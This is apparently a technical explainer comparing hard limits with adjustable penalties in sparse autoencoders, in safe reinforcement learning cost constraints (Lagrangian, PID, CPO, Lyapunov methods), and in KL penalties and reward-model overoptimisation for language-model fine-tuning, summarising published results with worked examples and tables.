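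Unlike a Lagrange multiplier that enforces a maximum, the controller also pushes L0 up when it is too low. This suits a comparison at equal L0, but a developer who only wanted to cap L0 would have no reason to push it up.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that the controller gives precisely matched L0s. They tested the SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features, at L0s from 15 to 45. JumpReLU with the controller and BatchTopK performed almost identically at detecting the true features at L0s of 20 and 25, and were close on reconstruction and on matching the features' directions. On this benchmark, the choice between a built-in count and an adjusted penalty had little effect on quality at the same L0.

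Results on language models are less consistent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations at least as well as TopK. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on two smaller models, but on Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU damaged the model's predictions less at L0s of 32 and 64. Each group was testing its own method, and the differences were modest.

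L1 also did better than its shrinkage would suggest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs trained with L1 matched the true directions best when they made the strength of each feature vary widely, but they don't know why. The measure compares only directions, so shrunken activations don't lower L1's score.

### What a fixed count costs

A feature that isn't among the k largest on any input gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it may never become active again. Researchers call such features dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initialising the encoder to match the decoder and adding an extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss. TopK training therefore still includes a tuned penalty, since the extra loss has its own coefficient, usually 1/32,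 but this coefficient can't change k.

Dead features occur with both hard limits and soft penalties. Anthropic trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and 34 million features, of which only 12 million stayed alive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead features with either JumpReLU or TopK, but an L1-based method left about 40% dead at one layer, even though they periodically reset the dead ones. In contrast, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that at an L0 of 15, BatchTopK left some features dead, while L1 with a gradually increasing coefficient left none. The training details seem to matter more than whether the limit is hard.

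TopK uses the same k for every input, so the marker at the start of a text gets as many features as a complicated sentence, even though it carries little information. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation and said they would ideally limit the average instead. BatchTopK does this by letting the count vary between inputs, so it no longer guarantees a limit for each one. Bussmann and colleagues found that this change generally led to better reconstruction of activations than TopK at the same average L0.

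TopK SAEs also become specialised to the k used in training. Gao and colleagues found that allowing slightly more than k features after training improved reconstruction, but allowing many more made it substantially worse. Training on two values of k at once fixed this but gave slightly worse results at the original k.

A sharp cut-off can also make results unstable. In Bal's SAE with k = 13, one feature was so close to the cut-off that rounding differences between Windows and Linux changed the audit's counts. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that the features TopK learns depend heavily on the random seed, and they rate L1 as more consistent. They propose adjusting each feature's bias to control how often it is active across inputs, rather than controlling how many features are active on each input.

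Someone also has to choose k. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) finds that an SAE mixes separate features together if its L0 is too high or too low.

### Adding a penalty to a fixed count

A developer can combine a count with a penalty. Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak L1 penalty and imposing TopK afterwards was sometimes better than reaching the same L0 with a stronger penalty. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) instead adds penalties while training TopK SAEs on image models.

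Jacquier and colleagues add an L1 penalty on only the activations that TopK discards, because the TopK loss does not depend on them. If k is 2, activations of 5, 3, 2.9 and 2.8 give the same output and loss as 5, 3, 0 and 0, even though the third and fourth features were nearly selected in the first case and inactive in the second. The added penalty is 5.7 times its coefficient in the first case and zero in the second. This encourages a feature to be either clearly active or nearly inactive, without shrinking the activations that TopK keeps.

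They tested the penalty on three image models and two datasets, with k set to 32, 64 and 128. Their main measure was how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other, where higher is better. The penalty improved the average score in all 18 combinations, by between 0.008 and 0.128, while the share of variance the SAE explained never fell by more than 0.001. Results also improved when checked against human labels. For one image model at k = 32, the average share of a feature's activations that came from its most common class rose from 24% to 38%.

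A second penalty uses the ratio of L1 to the square root of the sum of squared activations. Four equal activations give a ratio of 2, and a single activation gives 1, whatever their size. The penalty therefore concentrates activity in fewer features without rewarding smaller activations. It improved the similarity scores less than the first penalty did, but the SAEs lost less accuracy when Jacquier and colleagues kept fewer than k features after training. With either penalty, keeping more than k features no longer made the reconstruction worse.

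Applying the penalties to every feature can kill those that TopK never selects, because they get no gradient from the reconstruction loss to counteract the penalty. Jacquier and colleagues therefore penalise only features that TopK selects at least once in the batch. Without this restriction, the number of dead features in one SAE rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

The penalties also reintroduce a coefficient to tune. Jacquier and colleagues searched for a new value for every combination of model, dataset and k, and chose values from 0.00008 to 0.001 for the first penalty and from 0.0002 to 0.02 for the second. They found improvements over a broad range of values, so the search need not be precise. A poor choice can make the features less clear or the reconstruction worse, but TopK still keeps at most k features on every input.

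## Unsafe cost in reinforcement learning: do agents stay under the limit?

No activation function can cap the damage an agent does, so training has to estimate the cost from experience and steer it towards the limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) measures how close agents get to the limit with a fixed multiplier, the plain multiplier update and PID control.

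Spoor and colleagues used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four, a robot on a flat surface has to circle, reach a goal, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. In the other four, jointed robots earn reward for running fast but incur a cost above a speed limit. For each task, the team trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the last, and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. Those 2,000 runs show what each multiplier produces. Another 480 runs compare the three methods at two cost limits per task.

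### Return-cost frontiers

Plotting average return (the total reward in an episode) against average cost for the 25 multipliers gives an estimate of the Pareto front, the highest return available at each cost. Its slope is the extra return an agent can earn if the limit rises by one unit, so tightening the limit reduces return more where the front is steeper.

The slope can vary a great deal within one task. On PointCircle it is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above that. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. On PointButton it is roughly constant. A limit of 25 is therefore demanding in some tasks and easy in others. The front also depends on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test on PointCircle, an algorithm that reuses stored experience had a worse trade-off than PPO, the algorithm used in the main experiments.

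These shapes help explain why a fixed multiplier is hard to choose. In theory, once return and cost are on a common scale, training with a fixed multiplier leads to the point where the front's slope equals that multiplier. If the front is nearly straight, its slope is almost the same at many different costs, so a small error in the multiplier can change the cost a lot. A front that gets steeper again, like Hopper's, may have a stretch that no fixed multiplier can reach, as in the cosine example.

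### Average cost at the end of training

The table shows the average cost over the last 5% of training. Spoor and colleagues took each fixed multiplier from the point in the sweep where the average cost crossed the limit. The last column gives the method with the highest return among those whose average cost was within the limit.

| Task | Limit | Fixed | Plain multiplier | PID | Best within the limit |
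|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 10 | 3.91 | 9.61 | 4.10 | Fixed |
| PointCircle | 25 | 4.75 | 19.94 | 23.37 | PID |
| PointGoal | 10 | 8.49 | 9.06 | 27.47 | Plain |
| PointGoal | 25 | 25.48 | 25.52 | 30.84 | None |
| PointButton | 10 | 11.39 | 7.78 | 15.56 | Plain |
| PointButton | 25 | 14.11 | 26.73 | 24.85 | PID |
| PointPush | 10 | 11.88 | 8.88 | 10.68 | Plain |
| PointPush | 25 | 28.05 | 25.35 | 20.36 | PID |
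| Hopper | 25 | 6.31 | 24.54 | 26.56 | Plain |
| Hopper | 400 | 428.91 | 357.75 | 347.49 | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2.96 | 22.64 | 29.82 | Plain |
| Walker2d | 400 | 410.22 | 381.70 | 417.78 | Plain |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.82 | 22.26 | 16.76 | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 283.79 | 315.36 | 386.97 | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | 0.52 | 27.75 | 18.60 | PID |
| Ant | 400 | 506.27 | 323.48 | 376.74 | Plain |

The plain multiplier was the most predictable of the three methods. It used the same step size and starting value in all sixteen settings, and its average cost was always between 78% and 111% of the limit. The fixed multiplier's average cost ranged from 2% to 127% of the limit, and PID's ranged from 41% to 275%. By the strict definition of feasibility, the plain multiplier still failed in four settings, and the other two methods failed in seven each.

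The fixed multiplier missed the limit in both directions, even though it received the most tuning. Choosing its value took 250 runs per task, but a developer who needed only one value could use far fewer. Spoor and colleagues attribute one of the large misses to the smoothing they applied to the sweep results. On Ant, with a limit of 25, the agent incurred almost no cost but had an average return of −2,602, compared with 3,387 for the plain multiplier.

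PID did worse than the experiments of Stooke and colleagues suggest, and its settings are a likely reason. Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of gains, with no derivative term. By their formulas, when an agent has a cost of 27.47 and a limit of 10, each PID update adds about 0.0017 to the multiplier's accumulated part, while the plain update adds 0.61. The table is therefore weak evidence against PID control in general, but it shows that a controller with poorly suited gains can leave an agent's cost at nearly three times the limit.

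No method is best on every task, and Walker2d is the only task where the same method is best at both limits. This is partly because the reward lost by staying well under the limit depends on how steeply reward rises with cost. On PointCircle with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier used less than a fifth of the budget and earned only 2% less reward than PID. On Walker2d with the same limit, it used an eighth of the budget and earned 15% less than the plain multiplier. A method that exceeds the limit even slightly is ruled out. PID earned slightly more than the plain multiplier on Walker2d, but its average cost was 29.82, which is over the limit.

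Differences between seeds also matter. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, PID was the best method, with an average cost of 16.76, but the standard deviation over its ten runs was 28.28. If every run had stayed between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could not have been above about 13, so at least one run exceeded the limit. The final policies could also be far from optimal. On Ant, the plain multiplier earned less reward with a limit of 400 than with a limit of 25, although any policy that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one.

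Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, but they don't test this. With the plain multiplier, setting each limit 10% lower would have been just enough to bring all sixteen averages under the original limits, if the misses had stayed proportional to the limits. Individual seeds would have needed a larger margin.

### Keeping every update within the limit

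These figures cover only the end of training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, applies the limit at every update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the simplified problem that it solves each time as

maximise g · Δ subject to J + b · Δ ≤ d and ½ Δ · HΔ ≤ δ.

Here Δ is the change in the policy's parameters, J is the current cost and d is the limit. The vectors g and b are the estimated slopes of reward and cost. The matrix H measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour, so the second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one. CPO then checks the proposed step against its estimates of reward and cost, and shortens it if the step fails this check.

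Suppose the policy has two parameters and the step has a length of at most 1. The reward slope is (3, 4), the cost slope is (0, 5) and the limit is 25. The last column shows the penalty coefficient that would give the same step.

| Current cost | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost | Equivalent coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (0.6, 0.8) | +5 | +4 | 0 |
| 22 | (0.8, 0.6) | +4.8 | +3 | 0.35 |
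| 25 | (1, 0) | +3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 28 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −3 | 1.25 |

CPO recalculates the coefficient at every update, so it can't lag behind the cost as a Lagrange multiplier does. But like a controller without an integral term, it doesn't correct for past errors. Suppose the cost after every update is 2 higher than CPO predicts. When the cost is 27, CPO chooses an update that should lower it by 2, but the cost stays at 27, and the same thing happens at the next update. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising until the cost came down.

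*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym and used it to compare CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The suite has 18 environments for measuring progress on safety, and it rearranges the objects at the start of every episode so that agents can't memorise a route. CPO performed poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods. This result surprised the researchers, including CPO's lead author, and overturned an earlier finding in the field, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Safety Gym*.

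*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) found the same weakness. CPO earned the highest reward on PointGoal and PointCircle but exceeded its cost limit on four tasks, which the paper attributes to approximation errors. The Lagrangian methods' multipliers changed slowly and unsteadily, which made agents too cautious on PointCircle and slow to meet the limit on AntCircle.

Ray and colleagues criticise fixed penalty coefficients because they are hard to choose before training, and because a coefficient that leads to a safe final policy may still allow harm during training. They therefore recommend reporting the average cost over all of training, as well as the final policy's cost and reward. They also suggest that a learned cost function may transfer to new tasks more easily than a learned reward, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

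Agents trained with Lagrangian methods can also do harm during training. In the earlier RacecarGoal test, PPO with a plain multiplier averaged more than twice its cost limit over training. A cost limit therefore predicts an agent's final average cost much better than it predicts the damage done while learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that physical systems often need separate safeguards.

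### Dividing the budget between states

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, make this complaint about Lagrangian training and propose using a Lyapunov function instead. The function gives each state an allowance for the cost the agent may still incur from there. The allowance at the start must be within the limit. At every state, the immediate cost plus the expected discounted allowance at the next state must not exceed the current allowance. A policy that satisfies these conditions everywhere also meets the limit on expected total cost.

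Suppose the current policy has an expected discounted cost of 15, the limit is 25 and the discount factor is 0.99. The version that Chow and colleagues use in practice spreads the spare 10 units evenly over time. At each step, the new policy's action may raise the expected cost by up to 0.1 over the current policy's action. Over an endless episode, these increases add up to at most 10 after discounting, so the new policy's expected cost is at most 25.

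They enforce the conditions in two ways. The first adjusts the policy's parameters, using an average of the conditions over sampled states. This gives the same constraint as CPO, so it differs from CPO mainly in lacking CPO's extra check on each step. The second adds a final layer to the network, which replaces an action that breaks the estimated condition with the nearest action that satisfies it. Both guarantee safety throughout training only if the estimates of future cost are accurate.

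In simulated running and gathering tasks, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought costs below the limit and kept them there. With a Lagrange multiplier, costs hovered around the limit, even though Chow and colleagues had tuned the multiplier's starting value. Of the two ways of enforcing the Lyapunov conditions, the second often learned faster and exceeded the limit less.

In a harder task, a robot had to reach a goal while staying within a limit of 100 on the total energy of its collisions with obstacles. Every method Chow and colleagues tried finished above that limit, which they blame on estimation errors, randomness in the task and the limit being too strict. The Lyapunov methods still reached the goal within the collision limit more often than the Lagrangian one. One of the policies also drove a real robot 500 metres through an office with people walking about, though it sometimes stopped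 when it couldn't find a clear path.

The evidence therefore favours the Lyapunov approach for reducing violations during training, but does not show that it always prevents them. Stooke and colleagues judged that it had brought mixed improvements over Lagrangian methods, took considerable work to implement and came with no clear advice on tuning.

### A multiplier for each state

A budget for a whole episode also lets an agent behave dangerously at one moment if it is careful at others. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore set a limit at every state. They argue that a single multiplier penalises all states alike, which makes an agent too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Since a robot can be in infinitely many states, they train a second network to output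 a multiplier for each one.

Earlier multiplier networks oscillated even more than single multipliers. When training raises the multiplier for a state near an obstacle, the network may also raise it for safe states nearby. And when the agent starts to avoid a hazard, the network trains on fewer examples of it and may lose the penalty that kept the agent away.

The new method, ALaM, adds a squared penalty, as in the augmented Lagrangian, and gives the network an explicit target for each state:

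max(0, λ + ρ · F).

Here λ is the state's current multiplier, ρ is the strength of the squared penalty and F is the predicted discounted number of future unsafe steps. If λ is 2, ρ is 5 and F is 0.3, the target is 3.5. Training then fits the network to these targets. The older approach changed the network's weights in proportion to each violation, which could move a state's multiplier by much more or less than intended.

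In eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost among the methods tested. Replacing its targets with the older update brought back the oscillations. Its multipliers also plausibly reflect danger, since they increase around an obstacle as the robot speeds up and needs more room to brake.

A strict limit in every state would require F to be zero, but ALaM's default tolerance in these experiments was 0.1, to keep the agent from becoming too cautious. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, that tolerance permits a 10% chance of one immediate unsafe step, or one certain unsafe step about 230 steps later. The proof that ALaM converges to an optimal safe policy assumes that the problem is convex in the policy and that each update finds the exact optimum. Neither assumption holds in general for neural networks.

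### Single episodes

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) measures how often individual episodes go over budget. Its agents' network weights stay fixed on new tasks, and the agents improve only by using the record of what has happened so far. A multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. If two actions would otherwise be equally likely and one has a predicted cost one unit higher, a multiplier of 1 reduces the higher-cost action's probability from 50% to 27%.

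The multiplier starts at zero and changes after each episode, in proportion to the excess over the budget. On PointGoal, for example, a cost of 35 against a budget of 10 raises it from 0 to 15, half its maximum. Kwon and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed multiplier, chosen on training tasks to give the fewest violations without a clear loss of return. The excess in the table is an average over all episodes, counting those within budget as zero.

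| Environment | Episodes over budget, fixed | Episodes over budget, adaptive | Average excess, fixed | Average excess, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (hidden obstacles) | 19.0% | 18.0% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| PointGoal | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.43 | 3.88 |
| CarGoal | 18.7% | 16.4% | 5.06 | 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 18.0% | 15.8% | 2.25 | 1.99 |
| Ant | 17.4% | 18.4% | 1.78 | 2.23 |

The adaptive multiplier did slightly better than the fixed one in most environments and worse on Ant. Some of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty rather than from adapting, because the adaptive multiplier peaked above the fixed value on training tasks in PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah. Kwon and colleagues didn't test a fixed multiplier of the same average size.

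Neither kind of multiplier kept individual episodes reliably within budget. On PointGoal, the budgets ranged from 10 to 50, with an expected value of 30. The adaptive agent's average cost was only 9.69, but about one episode in seven still went over budget, by an average of 28. The multiplier starts at zero on each new task, so it provides no protection during the first episode.

Counting violations isn't enough either, because the count doesn't reflect their size. On Ant, turning on the adaptive multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%, but raised the average excess among those episodes from 1.56 to 2.23. The method predicts only the immediate cost of an action, so it can lead an agent to avoid a small cost now and incur a larger one later.

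A limit on the average still allows single episodes to go over budget, so a developer who cares about each episode has to limit both how often episodes go over and by how much.

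## Distance from the starting model: KL penalties, targets and stopping rules

Developers usually penalise a language model's distance from its starting point instead of capping it. The same penalty coefficient can lead to very different distances, so researchers have repeatedly replaced fixed coefficients with limits and targets.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let ρ(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the π that maximises

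average reward − c · KL(π, ρ).

Here c is the penalty coefficient, which RLHF papers usually write as β. The problem has an exact solution, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, use to check how close training gets to the optimum:

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y) / c) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = c · ln(π*(y) / ρ(y)) + c · ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

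c · ln Z − c · KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, which multiplies the starting model's odds between any two responses by exp(reward gap / c).

Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and the penalty coefficient c is 1. The odds of the better response rise from even to about 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%, and the KL divergence is about 0.11 nats. If the developer triples both rewards and keeps the same coefficient, the probability rises to 95% and the divergence to about 0.50 nats. With a fixed budget of 0.11 nats instead of a penalty, tripling the rewards doesn't change the policy, because the same permitted policy still has the highest average reward. The table adds two cases with a different starting model.

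| Starting probability of the better response | Rewards | Probability with c = 1 | KL with c = 1 | Coefficient that gives 0.11 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 and 0 | 73% | 0.11 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 and 0 | 95% | 0.50 | 3 |
| 10% | 1 and 0 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 1 and 0 | 96% | 0.03 | None |

In the last row, even a model that always gives the better response has moved only 0.105 nats, so the budget has no effect.

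A training run normally uses one coefficient for all prompts. If half the prompts resemble the first row and half the second, the average divergence at c = 1 is 0.31 nats, and most of it comes from the prompts with the larger reward gap. A budget on the average divergence would allow the same imbalance, while a separate budget for each prompt would need a separate coefficient for each prompt.

Lemma 1 of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, the equivalence result described earlier, shows that for a single prompt, every positive budget that restricts the model has a matching penalty coefficient. The paper also proves that the optimum for any coefficient is the constrained optimum for a budget equal to the distance it reaches, and that raising the coefficient never increases that distance. The lemma concerns distance from a target mix of perspectives, but the same argument works for distance from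 the starting model, because the starting model is strictly inside any positive budget.

The KL divergence that a coefficient produces depends on the prompt, the reward and the starting model, as the table shows. A coefficient that gave 0.11 nats with last month's reward model may give 0.50 with this month's. Ziegler and colleagues removed one source of variation by rescaling their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses. This would make the first two rows of the table identical, but a developer still wouldn't know what coefficient to choose.

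### Limits on each update

The dispute over KL coefficients was first about how far a policy moves in a single update, rather than how far it is from the starting model. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses data collected with the old policy to estimate how well a new one will perform, and the estimate gets less reliable as the two policies diverge.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that a new policy's true reward is at least its estimated reward minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where

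C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor and ε is the most that any single action can gain or lose compared with the policy's usual behaviour. Maximising this lower bound can never make the policy worse, so the theory supports using a penalty with coefficient C. But for γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε, which permits only tiny steps, and the researchers found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably. Their algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a cap on the KL divergence of each update. They set the cap at 0.01 nats in all their robot experiments.

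"Trust Region Policy Optimization" compares TRPO with a method that differs mainly in using a fixed penalty coefficient. The results for that method use the best of a range of step sizes, each three times the last. It did well on two easier tasks but never learned to make a hopping or a walking robot move forward, while TRPO learned both. A likely reason is that a fixed coefficient makes the size of each step proportional to the estimated slope of the reward. When the slope doubles, the step doubles and its KL divergence roughly quadruples.

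TRPO's cap is less strict than the theory requires. The theory limits the divergence in every state, which would mean far too many constraints, so TRPO limits the average. On a pole-balancing task, the only one small enough for a comparison, capping the average worked about as well as capping the maximum. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that the maximum divergence can be several orders of magnitude larger than the cap on the average.

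TRPO is also fairly complicated, and in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) looked for a method that worked with ordinary gradient descent. They also objected to fixed penalties, adding that the right coefficient can change as the agent learns, even within one problem. They proposed two replacements, both called PPO.

The first method adjusts the penalty coefficient after each update to keep the divergence near a target. If the last update moved the policy by less than the target divided by 1.5, the algorithm halves the coefficient. If it moved the policy by more than 1.5 times the target, the algorithm doubles it. With a target of 0.01 nats, the coefficient doesn't change when the divergence is between about 0.0067 and 0.015 nats. The researchers say updates far from the target are rare. The starting coefficient hardly matters, because the algorithm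 soon corrects it.

The second replacement, clipping, removes the incentive to move an action's probability too far from its old value, without measuring KL divergence. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.30 and turned out better than expected. With a clipping range of 0.2, further increases don't improve the objective once the probability reaches 0.36, which is 1.2 times the old value. Changes that training makes for other actions can still push the probability higher, so clipping isn't a cap.

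The researchers compared the methods on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. On each task, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 is the best result.

| Method | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| No limit or penalty | None | −0.39 |
| Clipping | Range of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive penalty | Target of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 nats | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
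| Fixed penalty | Coefficient of 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Clipping scored highest, and later methods for language models adopted it. But the table gives little support to the complaint about fixed penalties. The best fixed coefficient scored 0.72 and the best adaptive target 0.74, and any fixed coefficient from 1 to 10 did about as well as the adaptive rule. All the methods with any restraint did far better than the one with none.

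### Limits on total drift

A cap on each update doesn't limit how far the model ends up from its starting point. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the model's parameters. A hundred updates of 0.01 nats in unrelated directions would add up to about 1 nat, but a hundred in the same direction would add up to about 100 nats, if the square rule still held at that distance. A language model trained to increase a reward tends to keep moving in the same direction.

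Ziegler and colleagues therefore added a penalty on distance from the starting model to PPO. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise text. They wrote that the penalty keeps the responses varied and keeps the model in the range where the reward model's scores are still valid. In the story tasks, the penalty is also part of the goal, because the human judges assessed only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

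They soon found that runs with the same coefficient and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted the coefficient during training:

1. Measure the KL divergence from the starting model.
2. Subtract the target and divide by the target, to get the relative error.
3. Limit this error to between −0.2 and 0.2.
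4. Multiply the coefficient by 1 plus a tenth of the error.

The KL penalty coefficient can change by at most 2% per update, so it takes at least about 35 updates to double. A story-writing run has about 2,000 updates.

Like the controller that matches L0 between sparse autoencoders, this one can push the divergence up as well as down. The divergence is zero at the start of training, so the controller lowers the penalty coefficient by 2% at every update until the model nears the target. With a target of 10 nats, a model that would have settled at 4 ends up near 10. A developer who cares about safety may not want training to use the whole allowance.

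The KL targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for positive sentiment. For summaries, the researchers used fixed KL coefficients of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. If one summary's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.7 with the news coefficient and by 28 with the Reddit coefficient.

Training may also stop well short of the optimal policy. On a test task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the highest reward available at each KL divergence. After two million sample continuations, the number they used in their main experiments, their models' reward was still significantly below this maximum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The result of a limited run therefore depends on its length as well as the KL coefficient.

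Anyone setting a budget in nats also needs to specify what it covers. TRPO's 0.01 nats is an average per action, which for a language model would be one token (a word or part of a word). Ziegler and colleagues used 6 nats for a whole continuation of 24 tokens, or 0.25 nats per token. A total of 6 nats for a response of 1,000 tokens would be a far tighter limit per token.

### How far is too far?

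*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how response quality changes as a model moves away from its starting point. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised GPT-3 family language models against the proxies. They used the gold model's scores to check whether the responses had actually improved.

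They optimised either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

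reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, then tested it successfully up to about 10 nats, where n is 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

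A KL budget is hard to choose because the peak of the second formula, at d = exp(α/β − 1), depends on the reward model, and a developer who has only the proxy score can't tell where it is. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold α constant across reward models of different sizes, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at about 20 nats. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.3, the peak moves to about 106 nats. A budget of 20 nats would then give up much of the available improvement, while a budget of 106 nats would go far past the peak with the weaker reward model.

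Budgets may transfer better between language models than between reward models. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. But two sizes are not much evidence, and the Pythia models behaved less consistently. Budgets don't transfer between optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain, so the researchers advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

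Fresh data can also move the peak. If the developer retrains the reward model k times during training on responses from the current model, the formula predicts that the gold score will rise by β · d · ln k. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would raise it from about 1.8 to 4.3. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the researchers expect the formula to fail when the rounds get too short. Still, the prediction suggests that distance does harm mainly by taking the model away from the responses the reward model was trained on.

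### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with no KL penalty. In a separate test, with a language model and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty coefficient. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the starting model. A larger coefficient made the model settle at a smaller distance, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run at that distance.

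The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model. This fits the theory, since the optimal penalised policy has the highest proxy reward available for its KL divergence. But the gold score showed no measurable gain, so the gap between the two scores widened. A developer watching the proxy score would therefore have been more misled with the penalty than without it.

If this result holds generally, the choice between a penalty, a target and a stopping rule matters less than how far the model ends up from its starting point. That favours setting the distance directly. A developer could save checkpoints throughout one unpenalised run, measure each one's KL divergence from the starting model and keep the last one within the budget, without having to tune a coefficient. Comparing several distances with penalties would require a separate run for each.

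But the result may not hold generally. Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that it is particularly sensitive to the training settings, most of which they left at PPO's defaults. PPO also limits each update, which slows the total drift even without an explicit penalty. They don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than a penalty did. Their gold model replaced human judgment, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what people choose in comparisons and what they actually want.

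*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested some of these findings on methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred these models' responses to those in the dataset, with half the error of a quadratic curve. So overoptimisation doesn't require an explicit reward model. The paper also found that models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as the length of a response, as smaller models did. Adding a penalty on length didn't fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse. These experiments didn't compare a KL penalty with early stopping, so they leave the more surprising result of Gao and colleagues untested.

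*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* provides indirect evidence on that result. In its experiments, models were trained to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and then told to answer from the other side. After the same number of steps, models with a weaker KL penalty had lost more of their ability to follow that instruction, and training for longer also increased the loss. Penalty strength and training time again seem to control much the same thing, although the experiments didn't test whether models at equal KL divergence had lost equally much. According to the paper, strengthening the penalty or shortening training also gives up some of the intended benefits of training.

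### KL terms in 2025 and 2026

Many recent projects use GRPO, a variant of PPO that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the standard version, in which clipping limits the change from the model that generated the current batch, and a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient discourages drift from a fixed reference model, usually the starting point. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) keeps both the clipping and the KL penalty.

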